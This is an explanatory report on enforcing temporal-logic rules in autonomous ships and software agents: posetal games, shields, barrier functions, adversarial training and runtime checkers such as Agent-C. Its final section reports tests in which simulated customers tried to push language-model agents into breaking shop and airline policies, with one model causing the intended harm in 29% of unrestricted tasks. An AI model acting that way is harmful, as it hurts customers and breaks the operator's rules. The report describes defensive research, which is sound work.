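In a better test, experienced officers would judge each encounter without seeing the program's verdict. Suppose the program flagged violations in 100 of 500 encounters and the officers found them in 60, with 50 in common. The program would have raised 50 false alarms and missed 10 violations, which a comparison of the two violation rates, 20% and 12%, would not reveal. Studying those 60 disagreements would show which predicate or threshold in the formulas needs to change.

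### One ship overtakes while another crosses

Even a perfect translation of the pairwise rules can be impossible to satisfy when there are three ships. Suppose the running example includes a third ship, 400 m east and 500 m south of the ego vessel, heading north at 9 m/s. This ship is overtaking the ego vessel, which must therefore hold its course and speed. But the ego vessel must also give way to the westbound ship crossing from starboard, so R3 requires a turn that R6, the stand-on rule, forbids.

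Krasowski and Althoff's rulebook ranks R6 last, so it favours the sharper turn. But if the ego vessel made that turn here and held its new course, it would collide with the overtaking ship about 120 s after starting to turn.

A sensible captain might slow down instead. If the ego vessel braked at 0.048 m/s² to half its speed, the crossing ship would pass about 810 m away, and the overtaking ship would continue safely 400 m to the side. The law allows a give-way vessel to slow down, although other crews notice a change of speed less easily than a turn. But this maneuver would violate R3 because the ego vessel never turned.

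Krasowski and Althoff think regulators must close this gap in the COLREGS before autonomous vessels can operate commercially. Other programs have used makeshift solutions. In one simulation of reactive ships, for example, each ship responds to whichever conflict it detects first.

### A partial order of legal duties

Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues propose a more systematic answer in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (October 2026). They use a partial order, which ranks one legal concern above another only where the law does. Avoiding collisions comes first, because Rule 2(b) puts safety above strict compliance. Giving way and standing on both come below it but are not ranked against each other, because the COLREGS do not rank them.

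For any encounter, a program turns this general guideline into a collision score, a give-way score and a stand-on score for each ship with respect to every other ship. A score of zero means compliance and a negative score measures the violation, so a ship gains nothing by doing more than a duty requires. The collision score is the negative of the two ships' highest relative speed while they are in contact.

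One path is at least as good as another if, wherever it scores worse, it scores better on something more important. The table below applies this to the three-ship example. It uses only R3, R6 and the collision scores, because Lercher and colleagues do not use the emergency rule, which these ships would trigger immediately.

| Ego vessel's choice | Collision with crossing ship | Collision with overtaking ship | Gives way to crossing ship | Stands on for overtaking ship |
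|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | −8.5 | 0 | Violated | Satisfied |
| Turn 41° to starboard | 0 | −6.0 | Satisfied | Violated |
| Slow to 3 m/s | 0 | 0 | Violated | Satisfied |

Holding course and turning are incomparable because each leads to a collision with a different ship, and the law does not rank one collision above the other. Slowing down is better than both because it avoids a collision, which matters more than the give-way duty, even though turning fulfils that duty better.

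The other ships also choose their paths, and the best path for each depends on what the rest do. Lercher and colleagues therefore treat the encounter as a game and look for Nash equilibria, which are combinations of paths in which no ship can do better by changing its own path alone. They call it a posetal game, after "poset", short for "partially ordered set". If several equilibria exist, they select one using a shared score that puts collisions first and then adds up the other violations across all ships with equal weight. The law also does not specify this weighting.

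Each ship may add private goals, such as a short route, below its legal duties. It may also rank duties that the law leaves unranked. Lercher and colleagues prove that these additions can remove equilibria but never create them, so a private goal cannot make an illegal outcome acceptable. In a test with three ships, the legal duties alone allowed 102 equilibria. Adding the ships' route preferences left 17, and extra rankings by two of the ships reduced these to 11 and then 6.

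A regulator can refine the guideline in the same way. When one of the three ships was a fishing vessel, ranking duties by vessel type in the spirit of Rule 18 cut the number of legal equilibria from 92 to 50. In all 42 of the eliminated equilibria, a power-driven vessel failed to give way to the fishing vessel.

### Was the violation unavoidable?

The program also explains each violation. A violation is "unsatisfiable" if none of the ship's available paths would have satisfied the rule. It is "forced" if some path would have satisfied the rule, but every path that improves compliance with it makes something of higher or unranked priority worse. In the three-ship example, slowing down involves a forced violation, because the only path that gives way as R3 requires also causes a collision.

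Lercher and colleagues tested this on seven simulated encounters. No ship collided in any of the selected equilibria.

| Encounter | Ships | Violations, all forced |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 2 | 0 |
| Crossing with a fishing vessel | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 3 |
| Triangle with a fishing vessel | 3 | 1 |
| Crossing and overtaking | 3 | 2 |
| Priority encounter | 4 | 5 |
| Gauntlet | 4 | 2 |

In the triangle, each ship had to give way to one neighbour and stand on for the other. All three turned to starboard and broke their stand-on duties. Only two of each ship's 41 possible paths satisfied its stand-on duty, and both of those paths worsened its give-way score.

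Such a certificate is useful to an investigator, but it proves less than the word "forced" suggests. Neither giving way nor standing on ranks above the other, so the opposite choice could also receive a certificate. The program also changes only one ship's path at a time, so it does not rule out that the ships could have avoided the violation by acting together.

The certificate also depends on which paths are listed, as Lercher and colleagues acknowledge. In the three-ship example, the ego vessel could slow down, wait about 100 s until the overtaking ship has drawn level, and then turn 20° behind it before the 130 s deadline. This path would satisfy both R3 and R6, so if it were on the list, the violation would no longer be forced. The ego vessel would still not have followed the law as written, because it changed its speed, which R6 does not test.

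One of the certified violations looks like an error in the formalized rules. In the crossing and overtaking encounter, the program flags the fast overtaking ship for breaking a duty to stand on for the ship it was overtaking, but Rule 13(d) requires the overtaking ship to keep clear. The formulas may have reassigned the roles when the slower ship turned, the weakness the DNV researchers had already described.

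The same scores can identify a ship that ignores the rules. In four further tests, one ship always headed straight for its goal at full speed. The program identified it in three of them. In the fourth, the ship was entitled to hold its course, so it broke no rule.

This is a planning method with no learned policy. The program lists possible paths and compares their combinations, which numbered 164,934 in the largest encounter. Each ship commits to its whole path before the encounter begins, and the ships must exchange proposals by radio or data link. An ordinary ship with a human crew would not join this exchange and would not necessarily choose the predicted path. Lercher and colleagues plan a version that repeats the calculation during the encounter. The partial order could also serve a learning agent, for example by determining which duty a mask should relax when no action satisfies them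 all, but someone would first have to build and verify that mask.

### The 2026 code for autonomous ships

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code) at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The annexes to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) list the code as resolution MSC.595(111).

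The code covers cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is not mandatory. U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms both the date and the non-mandatory status. IMO plans to make the code binding in stages:

- In December 2026, the committee is due to re-establish a working group, which will prepare a framework for an "experience-building phase" with the voluntary code.
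- In 2028, work on the mandatory version is due, drawing on that experience.
- By 1 July 2030, IMO expects to adopt the mandatory code.
- On 1 January 2032, the mandatory code is due to enter into force.

The COLREGS are already binding, regardless of this timetable. IMO states that autonomous ships must also comply with its other applicable mandatory instruments. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026), which describes a draft from February, reports that the code incorporates the COLREGS by reference. The draft also required the navigation system to continuously monitor all the information it needs for safe navigation. It did not yet include more specific standards, such as requiring the system to interpret sound signals or radio calls, which most autonomous navigation systems cannot do.

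The draft was largely goal-based, describing the results a ship must achieve and leaving the technical means open. This leaves room for a masked agent, but it does not establish that a 20° turn is substantial or that 130 s is early enough. The developer would have to justify such numbers to the authority that approves the ship. Lercher and colleagues note that an IMO review in 2021 favoured keeping as much of the COLREGS as possible when adapting them for autonomous vessels, so the open-ended terms will probably remain.

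Under the new code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board. If a mask makes the ship hold its course when good seamanship calls for a turn, the master cannot escape responsibility just because the ship satisfied the formula.

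## What other ways are there to enforce temporal-logic rules?

Krasowski and Althoff search for compliant manoeuvres during the voyage, but other methods could enforce the same kind of rules. Some researchers compute the permitted actions in advance or limit the controls with an inequality. Others plan only inside regions that satisfy the temporal-logic formula, or use the formula as a training signal. These methods differ in what they guarantee, what model they need and how much computation they require.

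| Method | Guarantee | Model needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | No violation, whatever the modelled environment does | A finite model that includes everything the environment can do | Solving a game that grows rapidly with the number of variables |
| Probabilistic shield | A limit on risk, but some risk remains | A finite model with probabilities | Computing the risk of each action |
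| Barrier function | The system stays inside a safe set | Equations of motion, and limits on how others move | Finding a valid function, usually by hand |
| Planning in compliant reachable sets | The planned path satisfies the formula up to the horizon | A motion model and a traffic prediction | Computing sets at every replanning step |
| Robustness as reward | None | A simulator or recorded traffic | Training |
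| Falsification-driven training | None | A simulator with an adversary | Thousands of extra simulated voyages per update |
| Checking a language model's tool calls | No call makes compliance logically impossible | A record of past calls and access to current data | Extra running time |

### Solving a game in advance

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the permitted actions before training by solving a game between the agent and its environment. A smaller version of their water tank example can be solved by hand.

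The tank must always hold between 1 and 6 litres. Once a second, the agent sets an inlet valve to open or closed. While the valve is open, the level stays the same or rises by 1 or 2 litres. While it is closed, the level stays the same or falls by 1 litre. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least two seconds. If X means "at the next step", the rule for opening is

G((closed ∧ X open) ⇒ X X open)

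and the rule for closing is its mirror image. The shield follows in five steps:

1. Turn the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that records whatever part of the past matters to the rule. Here it has four states, because the valve is either open or closed, and has either just switched or is free to switch again.
2. Combine the automaton with the model of the tank. Four valve states and six water levels make 24 game states, plus an error state for any violation.
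3. Mark the states from which the agent cannot rule out an error. A valve that has just opened at 5 or 6 litres must stay open for another second, so the level could reach 7 or 8. A valve that has just closed at 1 litre could let the tank run dry.
4. Treat the marked states as errors too, and repeat until no new ones appear. Here the second pass finds none, so the agent can win from the other 21 states.
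5. In each winning state, permit only the actions that are certain to lead to another winning state.

The result for a valve that is free to switch is:

| Level | If the valve is open | If the valve is closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | Keep open | Open |
| 2 litres | Keep open | Either |
| 3 or 4 litres | Either | Keep closed |
| 5 or 6 litres | Close | Keep closed |

The shield forbids opening the valve at 3 litres, two steps before any violation. The level can reach at most 5 litres in the next second, but the valve must then stay open for another second, and the tank could overflow. In the original example, with a 100-litre tank and a three-second minimum, the game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, and Alshiekh and colleagues' program computes the shield in less than a second.

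This solves the problem of the empty mask, which Krasowski and Althoff tried to avoid by tuning parameters. Every winning state has at least one permitted action that leads to another winning state. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield forbids an action only if some environment that fits the model could force a violation afterwards. The ship's search lacks this property because it also excludes compliant manoeuvres that it never generates.

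The guarantee holds only while the real system behaves as the model allows. If the real tank filled faster than that, it would count as a win for the agent in the game, because no controller can guarantee safety under behaviour outside its model. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same kind of guarantee for agents based on deep neural networks, namely that the agent and its shield together never violate the specification.

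The method also covers only safety specifications, which are rules where any violation becomes certain within a finite time. "Turn within 130 s" is one, because a ship that has not turned by 131 s has broken the rule whatever it does next. "Turn eventually" is not a safety specification, because the ship could always turn later. The deadlines in R3 therefore make a shield possible in principle.

Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the learning agent can observe the shield's state, which lets them show that standard algorithms still converge. The ship agent doesn't have the corresponding information because its observations leave out the statechart. In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, which included small grid worlds, a simulated car and an Atari game, the shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones and often learned faster. But the models in these tasks were simple,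 and the grid-world models were exact.

### Shields for uncertain and continuous systems

An absolute guarantee can be impossible when the environment is uncertain. In Krasowski and Althoff's prediction model, a hostile ship could eventually catch the agent's vessel from any distance, so the agent could not guarantee compliance from any state on the open sea. Probabilistic shields, which Jansen and colleagues described in 2020, rank actions by risk instead. If three turns carried violation risks of 1%, 1.5% and 20%, a shield that permits up to twice the lowest risk would allow the first two.

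However, small risks add up over many steps. If every step carries an independent 0.1% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The designer also needs to know how likely other ships are to turn or give way, and a wrong estimate invalidates the bound. These probabilities would probably be harder to justify than limits on the ships' speed and acceleration.

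To build a finite game from continuous motion, a program can divide the possible states into cells, but it must then account for every movement from any point in a cell. With 50 intervals for each of the five numbers that describe the start of an encounter, the game has 50⁵ = 312.5 million cells. Recording the time since the encounter began, in 20 steps of ten seconds, raises this to 6.25 billion states, not counting how far the ship has turned. Coarser cells would reduce the number, but the shield would then forbid more safe actions.

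Several newer methods reduce this work or make it more flexible. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) moves the computation from design to operation, so the program can focus on situations that might soon arise. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) handles specifications with adjustable parameters, which would suit the marine rules because a regulator might change the minimum turn.

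### Limiting the controls with a barrier function

A control barrier function avoids the cells altogether. It is a function h of the system's state that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller must always satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −κh

where κ is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so h never becomes negative.

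Suppose a ship must stay at least 500 m from a fixed platform, so h is the distance minus 500. If κ is 0.01 per second, the ship may approach at up to 6 m/s from 1,100 m away, where h is 600, but only at up to 3 m/s from 800 m away. Slowing down in time requires braking at up to 0.06 m/s², well below the container ship's maximum of 0.24 m/s². If the agent proposes a faster approach, the controller can project the proposal onto the permitted range. This usually takes one small optimisation per step, which requires far less computation than searching through manoeuvres.

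A basic barrier keeps the system inside a fixed set, so a rule with a deadline needs a barrier that changes over time. For the turn in R3, h could be the ship's change of course so far minus 20° × t/130, where t is the number of seconds since the encounter began. Keeping h at or above zero forces a turn of at least 10° by 65 s and 20° by 130 s. This is stricter than the formula, which lets the ship wait before turning. For rules with several stages, an automaton can track the current stage and select the matching barrier.

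The 2019 method by Li and colleagues combines temporal logic with barrier functions, but it does not cover ordinary traffic. Replacing the platform in the example with another ship that could approach at 10 m/s shows why traffic is difficult. When h is 600, the two ships may close at no more than 6 m/s, so in the worst case the ego vessel would have to retreat at 4 m/s. When h falls below 50, it would have to retreat faster than its top speed of 9.5 m/s. No control input then satisfies the inequality, so h is not a valid barrier function.

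The designer could assume that the other ship holds its course, as Krasowski and Althoff do for give-way manoeuvres. The inequality would then be easy to satisfy, but the guarantee would no longer hold once the other ship turned. A barrier function requires less computation at each step, but it needs the same assumptions about other traffic as the ship's action mask does.

### Planning inside compliant regions

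The reachable sets used so far predict what other traffic might do. In 2023 Irani Liu and Althoff computed such sets for the controlled vehicle. Their program splits the vehicle's reachable set wherever a predicate changes value, for example from "behind the truck" to "beside the truck", and discards any part that cannot belong to a path satisfying the temporal-logic specification. The remaining parts form corridors through space and time, and an ordinary planner looks for a smooth path inside one of them.

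For example, suppose a car in the left lane is overtaking a truck and must be back in the right lane when it passes a no-overtaking sign 100 m ahead. The car drives at 25 m/s and the truck at 20 m/s. The car can move over once it has gained another 28 m on the truck or dropped back 15 m. The calculation leaves out the time the lane change takes.

- At constant speed, the car reaches the sign after 4 s. It has gained only 20 m, so it is still beside the truck and breaks the rule.
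- If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it reaches the sign after about 3.5 s and has gained about 30 m, enough to move in ahead.
- If it brakes at 3 m/s², it reaches the sign after about 6.7 s and has dropped back about 33 m, enough to move in behind.

The program would discard the positions beside the truck at the sign and keep two corridors, one ahead of the truck and one behind it. This method is not limited to a short list of actions, so it can find manoeuvres that a search like the ship's would miss.

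If the computed set contains everything the car can do and no part of it complies with the rules, then no compliant path exists under the predicted traffic. The ship's search cannot show this because it covers only a few kinds of manoeuvre. But finding a corridor doesn't prove that the car can drive through it. A simplified motion model can include movements that a real car cannot make, so the planner still has to find a path and check it.

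The program must repeat this computation as the traffic changes, and splitting the sets at every predicate can produce many small pieces. In 2024 Lercher and Althoff described a version that checks the formula while building the sets, so it doesn't extend pieces that have already failed the check. A learning agent could use the same method by choosing among the corridors, while a verified planner handles the details.

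The compliant corridors disappear if the program looks ahead too late. If the car is 50 m from the sign and accelerates at 2 m/s², it gains only about 13 m on the truck. If it brakes at 3 m/s² instead, it is slower than the truck by the time it reaches the sign, but still about 3.5 m further forward relative to the truck than when it began to brake. In both cases the car cannot move over in time, although it has not yet broken any rule.

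### Robustness as a reward

Learning can help a motion planner account for rule compliance beyond its planning horizon. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to estimate how well a car will comply with a rule in the future. They started from the common actor-critic method, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates the return from each state, and replaced the actor with a conventional motion planner. The planner generates two-second trajectories, discards those that are physically impossible or would cause a collision, and picks the one with the lowest cost. This cost includes the negative of the critic's estimate.

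The critic's reward is the robustness of a traffic rule plus a bonus for progress towards the destination. Huang and colleagues trained a separate critic for each of three German motorway rules:

- Keep a safe distance from the car in front.
- Do not drive faster than traffic in the lanes to the left, except in congestion and similar conditions.
- Be in the rightmost lane when passing a no-overtaking sign.

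They used 100 scenarios from drone recordings of German motorways. The recordings contained no such signs, so they inserted one into each scenario. Each critic trained for 20,000 steps.

The critic for the sign rule did learn to anticipate costs. With a sign at 300 m, a planner without a critic registers no cost until the car reaches 250 m and detects the sign. The critic's estimate starts to fall at about 230 m, which is about 20 m earlier, or 1.3 s at the car's starting speed of 15 m/s. The estimate also falls earlier in the left lane than in the right, which is correct because a car on the left needs more time to move over.

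The comparison is not entirely fair because the critic receives the distance to the sign from up to 100 m away, while the planner without a critic detects the sign only from 50 m. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better information rather than learning. Huang and colleagues report training curves and maps of the critic's estimates, but no violation rates. They rank the safe-distance rule above the sign rule and put the speed rule last. However, they trained and evaluated the critics separately, so the results do not show how the planner would resolve a conflict between rules. The estimates for the speed rule, which depends most on other cars, remained unstable.

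A more general weakness of using robustness as a reward is that the robustness of "always" is the smallest margin along the path, whereas reinforcement learning maximises a sum. Suppose a ship must stay more than 500 m from another and passes with margins of 400, 120, −20 and 200 m at four successive steps. It breaks the rule at the third step but collects a total of 700. A ship that keeps a margin of 100 m throughout obeys the rule and collects only 400. Training on the sum of these margins would therefore favour the violation. Capping the reward for large margins or adding a separate penalty for violations would reduce this effect, but neither guarantees compliance.

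### Training on encounters that go wrong

In Müller and colleagues' falsification-driven training, an adversary searches for movements of the other ship that make the agent break a give-way rule. Before each update, it searches 16 new encounters, simulating each up to 320 times, for a maximum of 5,120 simulations. The other ship must fulfil its own duties, so any violation is the agent's fault. The training set keeps the latest 1,024 encounters.

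The search needs to avoid vacuous satisfaction, in which the agent complies only because it never has to give way. An adversary that only minimised the rule's robustness would get little guidance from such voyages, because their score does not measure how well the agent would have responded. Müller and colleagues' program therefore first steers the other ship towards an encounter in which the agent must give way, and then looks for movements that make the agent fail to do so.

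A baseline agent trained on random encounters, and three other agents trained on adversarial ones, each with a different search algorithm. The training was repeated with ten random seeds, and all the agents were tested on 10,000 random encounters and 10,000 hard ones. The ranges in the table cover the three search algorithms.

| Test result | Trained on random encounters | Trained on adversarial encounters |
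|---|---|---|
| Random tests: reached destination | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| Random tests: duty to give way arose | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Random tests: complied, all voyages | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| Random tests: complied when the duty arose | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Hard tests: duty to give way arose | 66.1% | 47.1–49.8% |
| Hard tests: complied, all voyages | 57.6% | 86.7–86.8% |
| Hard tests: complied when the duty arose | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |

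In the random tests, including vacuous cases in the compliance rate hides the difference between the agents. The baseline agent had to give way in 210 of 1,000 voyages and did so correctly in about 164, or 78%. The other 790 voyages count as compliant because the agent never had to give way, which raises its overall rate to about 95%.

But the rate without vacuous cases can also mislead. The best of the adversarially trained agents had to give way in about 376 of 1,000 random voyages and failed to do so in about 38 of them, while the baseline failed in about 46. The improvement per voyage is small because the adversarially trained agents got into more encounters. In the hard tests, the improvement is large on either measure, with violations falling from about 42% of voyages to 13%.

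Each test set favours the agents that trained on similar encounters. The baseline trained on the same kind of encounter as in the random tests, while the hard encounters came from the other agents' training sets. Those other agents also complied more reliably in the random tests, which is good evidence for adversarial training.

However, arrivals on the random tests fell by about 30 percentage points. On the hard tests, all four kinds of agent reached the destination in only 26% to 31% of voyages. Müller and colleagues attribute the trade-off to larger evasive turns. The time limit may also have contributed. A voyage can last 80 steps, or 1,200 s, and travelling the roughly 10 km to the destination takes about 1,000 s even at 10 m/s, the highest speed without a penalty. A detour of a few minutes can therefore make a ship run out of time.

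Even the best agents broke the rules in about one in ten random encounters where they had to give way. Müller and colleagues suggest adding a safeguard, such as the ship's action mask, when the agent is in use. The mask might reduce performance less for an agent that had already learned to comply, but they did not test this.

### Temporal rules for language-model agents

Rules about the order of events also apply to agents that act through software. A language-model agent for customer service can call programs, known as tools, to do things like look up orders or issue refunds. The shop may require the agent to identify a customer before it opens an order. Whether a call breaks this rule depends on the calls before it, so a check has to consider the sequence.

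Some systems attach a check to each kind of event. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule consists of a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. For example, if the agent starts a payment above a set amount, the system can prompt the user to confirm it. ShieldAgent (2025) extracts rules from written policies and uses one agent to check another's actions against them.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system closer to the ship's action mask. Agent-C keeps a record of every tool call and its result. Developers write rules such as "before opening an order, the agent must have identified its owner". When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record and passes the record and the rules to a solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. If at least one continuation would satisfy the rules,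 the call goes ahead. Otherwise, the model must generate another call. If it fails too often, Agent-C substitutes a harmless error message.

Kamath and colleagues tested this on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table shows the retail results for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. DynaGuard is a second language model that checks each call against the written policy. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules.

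| System | Followed the rules | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

In 17 further retail tasks, simulated customers tried to make the agent break the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the intended harm in 29% of these tasks without restrictions and in none with Agent-C. However, Qwen3-32B completed slightly more airline tasks with AgentSpec than with Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so AgentSpec's designers might have obtained better results with it. Across the ordinary tasks, Agent-C increased Qwen3-32B's average time per task from 333 to 480 s.

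This guarantee is strong for rules about what must already have happened, because the agent can always refuse to open an order, and refusing breaks no such rule. An agent steering a ship has no equivalent safe action, because the ship keeps moving whatever the agent does, and holding course may itself break a rule.

Rules about what must happen later are harder to guarantee. Suppose an airline requires its agent to book a seat after charging the customer, and permits a booking only if the seat is free. When the agent proposes the charge, the solver looks for a continuation that satisfies both rules. It finds one in which the seat stays free, so Agent-C permits the charge. If another customer then takes the seat, the agent can no longer make the required booking. Agent-C would end the session with an error, but the customer has already paid. Kamath and colleagues' theorem covers only sessions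 that end normally, and they assume that no other process changes the data.

Agent-C lacks a predictive model with known bounds. It checks that some compliant future exists, whereas a shield checks that the agent can comply in every future its model permits. For ships, limits on speed and acceleration define those futures. Software agents seldom have comparable limits on what customers, websites or other programs might do next, but developers can sometimes create them. If the airline's system reserved the seat for ten minutes, a shield could permit the charge only while enough of that time remained to complete the booking.
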